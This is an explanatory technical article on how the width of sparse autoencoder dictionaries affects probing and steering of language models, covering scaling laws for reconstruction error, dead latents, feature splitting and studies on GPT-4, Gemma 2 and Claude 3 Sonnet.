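# Effect of sparse autoencoder dictionary width on probing and steering

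## What dictionary width is and how probing and steering use a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The number of entries is the dictionary's width. Researchers have trained dictionaries with anywhere from fewer than a thousand entries to tens of millions, and they use the entries for probing and steering. Probing means detecting from the model's internal state whether a concept is present in the text, such as positive sentiment in a review or the use of French. Steering means changing that state so that the model writes differently. A wider dictionary takes more compute to train and more space to store, and experiments on width test whether it improves probing or steering.

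### Activations, latents and width

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, from layer to layer. Most experiments on width use activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each residual stream vector has 4,096 coordinates. A single coordinate rarely represents one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap.

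A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions without labels. It takes an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns $x$ into $M$ numbers, one for each hidden unit, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second equation, the decoder, uses a matrix with one column $d_i$ per hidden unit, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its activation $z_i$. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of non-zero $z_i$ small.

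*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latents" for an SAE's hidden units and "features" for whatever concepts the model itself represents. The distinction matters for arguments about width, because a dictionary with a million latents is not evidence that the model has a million features.

Dictionary width is $M$, the number of latents. Dividing it by $n$, the number of activation coordinates, gives the expansion factor. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) compares dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents from the Llama Scope collection. The activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the expansion factors are 8 and 32. The same width gives a different expansion factor in a model with a different number of coordinates. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has an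 expansion factor of about 21 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. L0 divided by width is the rate at which the average latent fires, so wide dictionaries consist mostly of latents that rarely fire. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about one token in 330 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on about one in 21,000 in a dictionary of about a million.

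Some latents never activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) counts a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and cites an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The width usually quoted includes dead latents, so it can overstate how many are usable.

Three choices of $\sigma$ recur in the experiments. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 is $k$. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens. During training, L0 averages $k$, but individual tokens can use more or fewer latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes each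 latent whose value is below a threshold learned for that latent. Its training penalizes the number of active latents, which controls L0 only indirectly.

### How a probe uses the dictionary

The standard way to probe with a dictionary is the k-sparse probe, a classifier that uses only a few latents. (This $k$ is separate from the $k$ in TopK.) In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) build their probes as follows.

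1. They run the language model on a set of labelled prompts, take the activation at the last token of each, and pass it through the encoder. Every prompt now has $M$ numbers, most of them zero.
2. For each latent $i$ they average its activation over the positive prompts, which gives $\mu_i^{+}$, and over the negative prompts, which gives $\mu_i^{-}$, and take the absolute difference:

$$\Delta_i = \lvert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rvert.$$

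3. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest $\Delta_i$ and discard the others.
4. They fit a logistic regression on those $k$ numbers, which learns one weight per latent and outputs a probability that the prompt is positive.
5. They score the probe on prompts it has not seen, using the AUC.

The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

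Kantamneni and colleagues use $k = 16$ for probes that a person can inspect and $k = 128$ for performance. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses $k = 1$, 2 and 5, with a focus on 1, and averages each latent over all tokens of the text instead of reading it at the last token. A small $k$ tests whether the dictionary has a latent that matches the concept, while a large $k$ tests only whether the concept is somewhere in a modest set of latents, which is much easier to satisfy.

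The baseline is the raw-activation probe, a logistic regression on the $n$ coordinates of $x$ with no dictionary. It is hard to beat because the encoder computes $z$ from $x$ alone, so a dictionary of any width cannot add information about the text. A dictionary can arrange the information so that a classifier finds it from fewer or noisier examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage. SAEBench also uses a weaker baseline, a probe on the $k$ best single coordinates of the residual stream. Beating that baseline shows that latents line up with concepts better than coordinates do, but someone who only wants a good detector would have no reason to limit the probe to a few coordinates.

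### How steering uses the dictionary

A probe needs the encoder only. Steering relies on the decoder, since the column $d_f$ is what latent $f$ writes into the reconstruction. The simpler of the two common operations adds a multiple of that column to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When the decoder columns have length 1, as in Gemma Scope, $\alpha$ is also the distance the activation moves, so strengths can be compared between dictionaries.

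The second operation, clamping, fixes the latent at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set it out in three steps. First they compute the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$. Then they replace $z_f$ by $\alpha$ and leave every other latent alone, which gives an edited code $z_{\text{int}}$. Finally they decode the edited code and put the missing part back:

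$$x' = \hat{x}(z_{\text{int}}) + e.$$

Without the last step the model would have to run on an imperfect copy of its own state, and any change in its behaviour might come from the bad copy. With it, nearly everything cancels. The decoder is linear, so editing one latent moves the reconstruction by $(\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$, and the whole procedure reduces to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f.$$

Clamping and adding are the same operation if the latent was inactive. If it was already active, clamping adds only the difference between $\alpha$ and its current activation, and clamping to zero removes its contribution.

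Wide dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but a steering experiment of this kind does not benefit directly, because the reconstruction error drops out of the reduced formula. The experiment uses only one column of the dictionary and, for clamping, one activation. Extra width can therefore help steering only by supplying a better column, and it can hurt if someone mistakenly picks a worse one from the longer list. The steering strength $\alpha$ also needs tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen try values from 100 to 575 and choose one for each latent separately, because they do not expect all latents to work best at the same value.

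### Two expectations about extra latents

The argument for wide dictionaries is that models represent many concepts. A model such as GPT-4 has very broad abilities, and Gao and colleagues hypothesise that representing its state faithfully requires a correspondingly large number of latents. In a narrow dictionary, many concepts have no latent of their own, so a probe or steering experiment that targets one of them has to use the latent of a related concept. On this view, a wider dictionary gives more concepts their own latent, so the sensible choice is the widest dictionary that resources allow.

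The opposite expectation is that the new latents split concepts the dictionary already covered into finer ones, which is called feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues describe both views and give a reason for the second, which is that the pressure towards sparsity may favour latents for frequent combinations. For example, a text about a blue square activates two latents if "blue" and "square" are separate, but only one if the dictionary is wide enough to include a latent for "blue square". Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could give every possible activation its own entry and reconstruct perfectly, but it would reveal no structure. A falling reconstruction error therefore doesn't show which expectation is correct.

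A made-up example shows how splitting can affect a probe. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent that fires at strength 5 on every French text and on nothing else. Its difference of class means is 5, and a probe with $k = 1$ reaches an AUC of 1. Now suppose a wider dictionary has ten latents in its place, each firing at strength 5 on a different tenth of the French texts. Each difference of means is then 0.5, so a latent only loosely related to French may rank above all ten. Even if the probe selects one of the ten, that latent doesn't fire on the other nine tenths of the French texts, so the AUC is only 0.55. A probe with $k = 10$ that selects all ten reaches an AUC of 1 again.

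Splitting is not always a loss, since the narrower latent is better for someone who wants to detect Canadian legal French. The second expectation predicts that broad concepts will be harder to probe at small $k$, and that steering will produce one variety of a behaviour when the experimenter wanted the general kind. The effect of width is also unsettled for newer designs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its encoder-free method keeps improving between 16,000 and 524,000 latents, where standard SAEs largely level off.

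### What has to stay fixed

Two dictionaries of different width usually differ in other ways, and some of these differences affect probing and steering as much as width might.

L0 is the first thing to check when comparing widths, because the same sparsity penalty does not produce the same sparsity at every width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) lists two GPT-2 dictionaries with identical penalties, one with 768 latents and an L0 of 35.2, the other with 1,536 latents and an L0 of 39.5. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their benchmark scores correlate strongly with L0, so a difference in score between two such dictionaries could come from width or from L0. TopK and BatchTopK avoid the problem because they set L0 directly. With JumpReLU, researchers have to train several dictionaries and pick those with an L0 near the target, and Bussmann and colleagues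 object that this has led to direct comparisons between dictionaries of significantly different sparsity. SAEBench aims for the same six L0 values, from 20 to 640, at each width, so widths can be compared across that whole range.

Training length is harder to control fairly. In Gemma Scope, the dictionaries with 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion, so the widest dictionaries were trained four times as long as the narrowest. Karvonen and colleagues trained every width on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This removes the confound but biases the comparison against wide dictionaries, which take longer to converge. Gao and colleagues estimate that the tokens needed for convergence grow roughly as width to the power 0.6 or 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times wider needs five to six times as many. When a wide dictionary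 does worse after equal training, this may be partly because it has not converged.

The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, affects which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They counted two latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared 30% of their latents, and the overlap shrank as width grew. Learning different latents does not necessarily make probes worse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also report somewhat reassuring results from 96 runs on GPT-2, where many latents recurred in nearly every run and those that rarely recurred contributed little to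 reconstruction.

Steering with a single latent is more sensitive to the seed, since there are no other latents to average over. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), three dictionaries with the same width and sparsity but different seeds scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% on one steering test. That model processes images of the sky, and the variation between seeds may be smaller or larger in language models. Using the same seed for both widths only partly solves the problem, because matrices of different shapes still start from different random values. Training dictionaries with several seeds at each width would show whether the gap between widths exceeds the variation between seeds. Gemma Scope, the most widely used set of public dictionaries, does not allow this check. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it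 had initialised every SAE in the set with the same seed.

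## OpenAI's scaling study and the law for reconstruction error

Later work on width often starts from a formula that Gao and colleagues published at OpenAI in June 2024, which predicts an SAE's reconstruction error from its width and L0. Researchers at Anthropic had fitted scaling laws for SAEs two months earlier, but the loss they used combined reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed, so they could isolate the effect of width.

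OpenAI trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, ending with GPT-4 itself. The narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries have 2,048 latents. The widest GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The activations come from late in each network, where they should represent many concepts without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. All errors are normalised so that 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation.

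### Training very wide dictionaries

Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which zeroes only negative values, and added an L1 penalty to the training loss, a constant times the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty reduces the number of active latents, but it also shrinks their activations, so the reconstruction undershoots. Gao and colleagues measured this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then refitting the active values to minimise the error. The values rose on average in ReLU dictionaries but not in TopK ones. TopK needs no penalty, so training only minimises the reconstruction error. At an L0 of 128, TopK dictionaries also improve more with extra width than ReLU dictionaries do, so the benefit of extra latents depends partly on the training method.

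Dead latents were the other obstacle. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the team's tests. A latent that never ranks among the $k$ largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no signal with which to improve it. Gao and colleagues used two remedies. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detects the same direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss that puts dead latents to work on whatever the living ones miss:

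$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}.$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the error $e$ that uses only dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest values. The extra term increases compute by about 10%. With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, compared with about two thirds in the earlier 34-million-latent dictionary. However, a latent counts as alive even if it fires only once in nine million tokens, and few probing datasets would contain any activations of such a latent.

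### The joint law

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4 dictionaries of several widths to convergence at several values of $k$ and fitted one formula to the errors. In their notation $n$ is the width, which the equations of the previous section called $M$:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k).$$

The first exponential has a fitted constant $\alpha$ of $-0.50$ and coefficients of $0.26$ on $\ln k$, $-0.017$ on $\ln n$, and $-0.042$ on the product $(\ln k)(\ln n)$. The second has a fitted constant $\zeta$ of $-1.32$ and a coefficient of $-0.085$ on $\ln k$.

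The first exponential is the reducible part of the error, which shrinks as the dictionary widens. For a fixed $k$ it is a power law in $n$ with exponent $0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$. The second exponential doesn't contain $n$ at all, so it acts as a floor that extra width cannot lower. At $k = 32$ the whole formula reduces to

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.493\, n^{-0.1626} + 0.199.$$

The table works this out for three widths, with the total at $k = 128$ for comparison.

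| Width | Reducible part, $k=32$ | Floor, $k=32$ | Total error, $k=32$ | Total error, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.308 | 0.199 | 0.507 | 0.428 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 | 0.231 |

Each doubling of dictionary width removes about 11% of the reducible part of the reconstruction error, so halving that part requires a dictionary 71 times as wide. The total error falls even more slowly because it includes an irreducible floor, which makes up 39% of the error at 16,384 latents and 67% at 16.8 million.

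Raising L0 can reduce the error as much as a large increase in width. Going from 32 to 128 active latents at a width of 16,384 lowers the error to 0.428. With 32 active latents, the same error would take a dictionary of about 100,000. The exponent grows with $k$, from 0.163 at $k = 32$ to 0.221 at $k = 128$, so each doubling of width helps more when more latents are active.

The lower two rows of the table are extrapolations. The dictionaries that Gao and colleagues plot with the joint fit all have fewer than a million latents, and they lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence. The law also holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of coordinates in an activation. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, the trends bend at $k = 512$, where the dictionary learns many latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

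The coefficients apply to GPT-4 and would differ for another model. Holding $k$ at 32, Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the GPT-4 family and found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent is also worse in larger models, so each doubling of width reduces the error less. A width that seems large for a two-billion-parameter model may therefore be small for a frontier model, and most public experiments on width use small models.

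A normalised error of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself. One way to judge it is to run the language model on the reconstruction instead of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts text. A common score sets the model's loss with the activation zeroed at 0% and its normal loss at 100%. The 16-million-latent dictionary scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues consider this score misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model with the same loss would have needed. By that measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstruction performs like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

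### The error that width does not remove

Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, because an arbitrarily wide dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything, but they included one because the fit was substantially worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured behave like noise. To see how the error scales for noise, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors with 768 coordinates. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real GPT-2 activations of the same size. At that rate, halving the error takes a dictionary about 33 million times as wide. Such a slow decline would look constant over any range that someone could test, so the floor in the law may be a very slow power law.

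Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this remaining error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. The part that the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. A concept with its own direction but no latent leaves its contribution in the error. A linear map can predict that contribution, and a wider dictionary could learn the direction. But if the nonlinear error is not a sum of such directions, adding latents may never capture it.

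The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less in wider dictionaries. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew, so all the improvement came from a drop in the linear part. This fits the expectation that extra latents pick up concepts the narrower dictionary missed. It also suggests that the number of such concepts is limited at a given sparsity. At the other layers examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though Engels and colleagues had too few dictionaries there to be sure.

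Engels and colleagues have weaker evidence that the linear and nonlinear errors differ in nature, because it consists of modest gaps from a single dictionary. They trained new SAEs on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They also tried to improve on the encoder by keeping the decoders and searching for better activations on each token. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

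They also compared errors token by token. Multiplying a narrow dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicts a wide dictionary's error on that token well, though less well as the difference in width grows. Wide and narrow dictionaries therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens.

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted it at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, too few to estimate a floor, so they fitted the power law there without one. With 50 active latents, the exponent starts high at the input, dips in the middle layers, peaks about five sixths of the way through and drops again at the end. Near the peak it comes within about 0.03 of 0.181, the exponent the GPT-4 law gives for $k = 50$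 at the same relative depth.

That agreement means less than it seems to, because the GPT-4 exponent comes from a formula with a floor, and leaving out the floor makes the fitted exponent smaller. In the table above, the total error at $k = 32$ falls from 0.507 to 0.356 as width grows 64-fold. A power law without a floor would need an exponent of only 0.085 to match this, about half the 0.163 in the formula with a floor. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at six layers that have more widths. Three of these layers are in Gemma 2 2B, where the exponent ranges from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor but only from 0.38 to 0.40 with one, so most of the apparent difference in scaling between the three layers comes from their different floors.

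Zaher and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the cloud of activations at each layer, mainly its intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature is how far the cloud bends away from a flat surface. A sum of $k$ dictionary columns always lies in a flat subspace, so if $k$ is small, the sum misses the bend, however wide the dictionary is. To separate the two effects, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial clouds in which they set dimension and curvature independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly governed how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mainly governed the error left at the largest width. When the clouds were perfectly flat, the SAEs reconstructed them almost without error. In Gemma, the layers with higher dimension and curvature also had higher error floors, but six layers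 are weak evidence for that pattern.

Another weakness of the Gemma fits is that, before fitting floors, Zaher and colleagues discarded points where the error rose with width, which no version of the law allows. Most of these points came from the dictionaries with about 524,000 and 1 million latents, which are probably the furthest from convergence. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary with 128,000 latents also had a higher error than the one with 16,000. The law describes what width can achieve after enough training, so a wide public dictionary may reconstruct less well than the law predicts.

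### Why a lower error does not imply better latents

Even where the error falls with width, part of the fall is automatic. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary can pass more information through the same number of active latents. Before counting the size of each activation, the choice of which 32 latents are active can convey up to about 330 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and up to about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. This extra capacity makes a low error easier to reach, whether or not the latents match anything in the model. Gao and colleagues therefore call comparisons of raw error between widths unfair, and describe training each dictionary only to the lowest error its compute budget allows as "arguably unprincipled".

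Karvonen and colleagues make the point with the same extreme case as Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1. It would reconstruct perfectly but be useless for probing and steering. Suppose a probing dataset contains 1,000 French texts, each with its own latent. The best single latent fires on only one of them, which gives an AUC of 0.5005, barely above guessing. Steering with that latent would push the model towards its state while reading that one text, and there is no reason to expect this to produce French in general. The floor in Gao and colleagues' law therefore cannot be a literal limit at infinite width, since their formula predicts a positive error at any width for $k = 32$, whereas this dictionary would have none.

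Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but feature splitting can move a finite dictionary towards it while reconstruction error falls. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, and found that gains on such measures do not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

### Tests of the latents by width

Gao and colleagues also tested the latents directly, because they did not consider reconstruction the goal. Most of these tests used dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, across a grid of widths and values of $k$.

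The test closest to probing uses 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels. They include the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of parliamentary speeches, the topic of news stories, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each dataset, Gao and colleagues fit a separate one-variable logistic regression to every latent and keep the best:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b))\big].$$

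Here $y$ is the label, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. The result is the probe loss, and lower is better. In GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally had a lower probe loss. Raising $k$ also lowered the loss, up to a point.

OpenAI's researchers tracked GPT-4 dictionaries of about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents during training. Probe loss kept falling, although the training never used the probe labels, and it dropped below the 0.600 achieved by the best single residual stream coordinates. In the 16-million dictionary, the latents that did well on the probing datasets only began to develop after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training, so an earlier evaluation would have underestimated that dictionary.

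Two details make this test favor wide dictionaries more than a practical probe would. First, $z_i$ is the latent's value before TopK sets most latents to zero, so a latent can score well on texts where it never becomes active. That hides some of the damage from splitting, because the latent for one kind of French text may still have a raised value on other kinds. Second, the test keeps only the best-scoring latent, and a wider dictionary has more latents that could match well by chance. Gao and colleagues raise different objections, calling the metric "quite noisy" and noting that it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should represent.

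A second test checks whether a simple rule can describe when a latent fires. Earlier automated scores mostly rewarded recall, the share of a latent's activations that an explanation covers, so an explanation could score well while being far too broad. For example, "stop" gets a high score as an explanation for a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues expected this problem to worsen as latents become more specific, so they also measured precision, the share of predicted activations that occur. To limit the computation needed, they used a method called Neuron to Graph, which takes up to 16 examples that activate the latent, finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. The resulting token patterns are the explanation.

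Latents in wider and sparser dictionaries were generally easier to explain with token patterns. Splitting would also produce this result, since a token pattern can describe a latent for one phrase more easily than a latent for an abstract theme. The patterns were also crude. When the team ran GPT-2 on latent values predicted from the patterns alone, the best dictionary beat a baseline that predicts each token from the previous one, but the patterns left most of what the dictionary reconstructed unexplained.

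The third test measures how widely a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token over 16 positions. They summarised these changes $v$ as an effective number of affected entries:

$$\left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2.$$

This measure equals $m$ if $m$ entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10 to 14% of the entries, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. The effects generally became sparser as dictionaries widened. A latent with fewer effects should be more predictable to steer with. But splitting would probably also make effects sparser, because a more specific latent should influence fewer words.

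Only the probe test measures whether a dictionary contains latents for concepts chosen in advance, many of them broad, and Gao and colleagues found it noisy. They reported no comparison of steering between widths. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents, they clamped a profanity latent to negative values, and the model swore much less, except where it was copying from the prompt. They left the search for steering vectors to future work.

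## What the added latents represent

To find out what a wider dictionary adds, researchers train dictionaries of several widths on the same activations and compare their latents. They have found both latents for new concepts and finer versions of latents in the narrower dictionaries, so the question is how much of the extra width goes to each.

### Feature splitting in a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) coined the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from a one-layer language model's 512 MLP neurons, which are hidden units that process each token separately.

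One example is base64, a format that writes binary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 latents, three latents together cover the same strings. One responds more to letters and another to digits. The third fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Its pattern was not obvious until researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

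These distinctions correspond to differences in the tokens the latents predict. The digit latent predicts mostly the same tokens as the letter latent, but it gives much less support to digits. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit almost never follows a single-digit token. The finer latents also have more specific effects on the output. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose supports generic continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a machine learning version supports "dataset" and "classifier", while an abstract algebra version supports "quotient" and "subgroup".

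Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A narrower dictionary would summarise this set, with one latent for each cluster. If so, the choice of width matters less than it might seem, because every width describes the same concepts at a different level of detail.

A competing explanation is that the wide dictionary's latents are artificial combinations, like the "blue square" latent described earlier. The latents for "the" fit both explanations, since "the" in machine learning prose could be its own concept or a combination of a word and a topic. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary widens, so the refinement is not a simple tree.

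### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The strongest argument for width comes from a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. All three averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

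Latents continued to split at this scale. The 1-million dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven that are more specific. The two wider dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes that has no counterpart among the nearby latents in the 1-million dictionary.

Even the widest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. To study what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they chose 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

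1. They ran the model on a short prompt that names the concept and took the five latents with the highest activation on the last token.
2. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of those latents fires on.
3. A person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept as the most important part.

Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of living latents in that dictionary. When frequencies were rescaled by N, the curves relating frequency to this chance were nearly the same for all three dictionaries. The table applies this rule to the reported shares of dead latents.

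| Width | Dead latents | Living latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million tokens |

The widest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the narrowest, but the rarest concepts it represents are only about 11 times rarer, because most of its latents are dead. If only 7% were dead, as OpenAI achieved with 16 million latents, they would be about 30 times rarer.

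If the rule continues to hold, a dictionary needs around a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that the training data may have to grow in proportion to the number of latents, if a concept must appear some fixed number of times for a dictionary to learn it. OpenAI estimated slower growth based on reconstruction error. Rare concepts contribute little to average error, so the error could level off well before the dictionary has latents for them.

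A dictionary can still capture information about a concept when it has no latent for that concept. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City, so a probe with several latents could detect a concept that has no latent of its own. Steering with one latent can't use such a combination.

The frequency rule also comes from concepts that are easy to count. Templeton and colleagues estimated frequency by searching text for the concept's name, which produces false matches for words like "lead". This method can't count occurrences of deception or sarcasm, so the rule may not carry over to abstract concepts. The team also couldn't tell whether rare concepts lacked latents because they were rare in the dictionaries' training text or because they were rare in Claude's, since the two texts were very similar. Training a dictionary on text where a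 rare concept appears often might produce a latent for it without extra width, or it might fail because the model represents the concept poorly.

### Stitching dictionaries together

The San Francisco and earthquake latents are individual cases. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues developed a way to sort every latent in a dictionary, which they describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared neighbouring widths. For each latent $i$ of the wider dictionary, with decoder column $d'_i$, they looked for the closest column $d_j$ in the narrower one:

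$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d'_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d'_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent with $s_i$ below 0.7 counts as novel. The others are called "reconstruction latents" because they mostly reconstruct what the narrower dictionary already covers. Comparing columns takes much less compute than checking whether two latents fire on the same text, and the two measures agree closely above a similarity of 0.5.

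The threshold of 0.7 comes from an experiment in which Leask and colleagues added the contribution of each latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in error. The error should fall if the latent carries new information and rise if it duplicates existing information, because the reconstruction then includes the same concept twice.

The team's overall estimate was that about 35% of a wider dictionary's latents are novel and about 65% are similar to existing ones. For this pair, the novel share is 43%, or 657 latents. Of these, 628 lowered the error when inserted individually and 29 raised it. Of the 879 similar latents, 598 raised the error and 281 lowered it. The threshold therefore identifies novel latents more reliably than redundant ones. In total, 59% of the wider dictionary's latents lowered the error, a more favourable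 figure for width than the 35% estimate.

One novel latent in the wider dictionary represents the phrase "make sure". The closest columns in the narrower dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the narrower dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the wider dictionary's error is only 0.29 higher.

Inserting all 657 novel latents reduced the narrower dictionary's error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap between the two dictionaries. It also raised L0, because the inserted latents can fire in addition to the existing ones.

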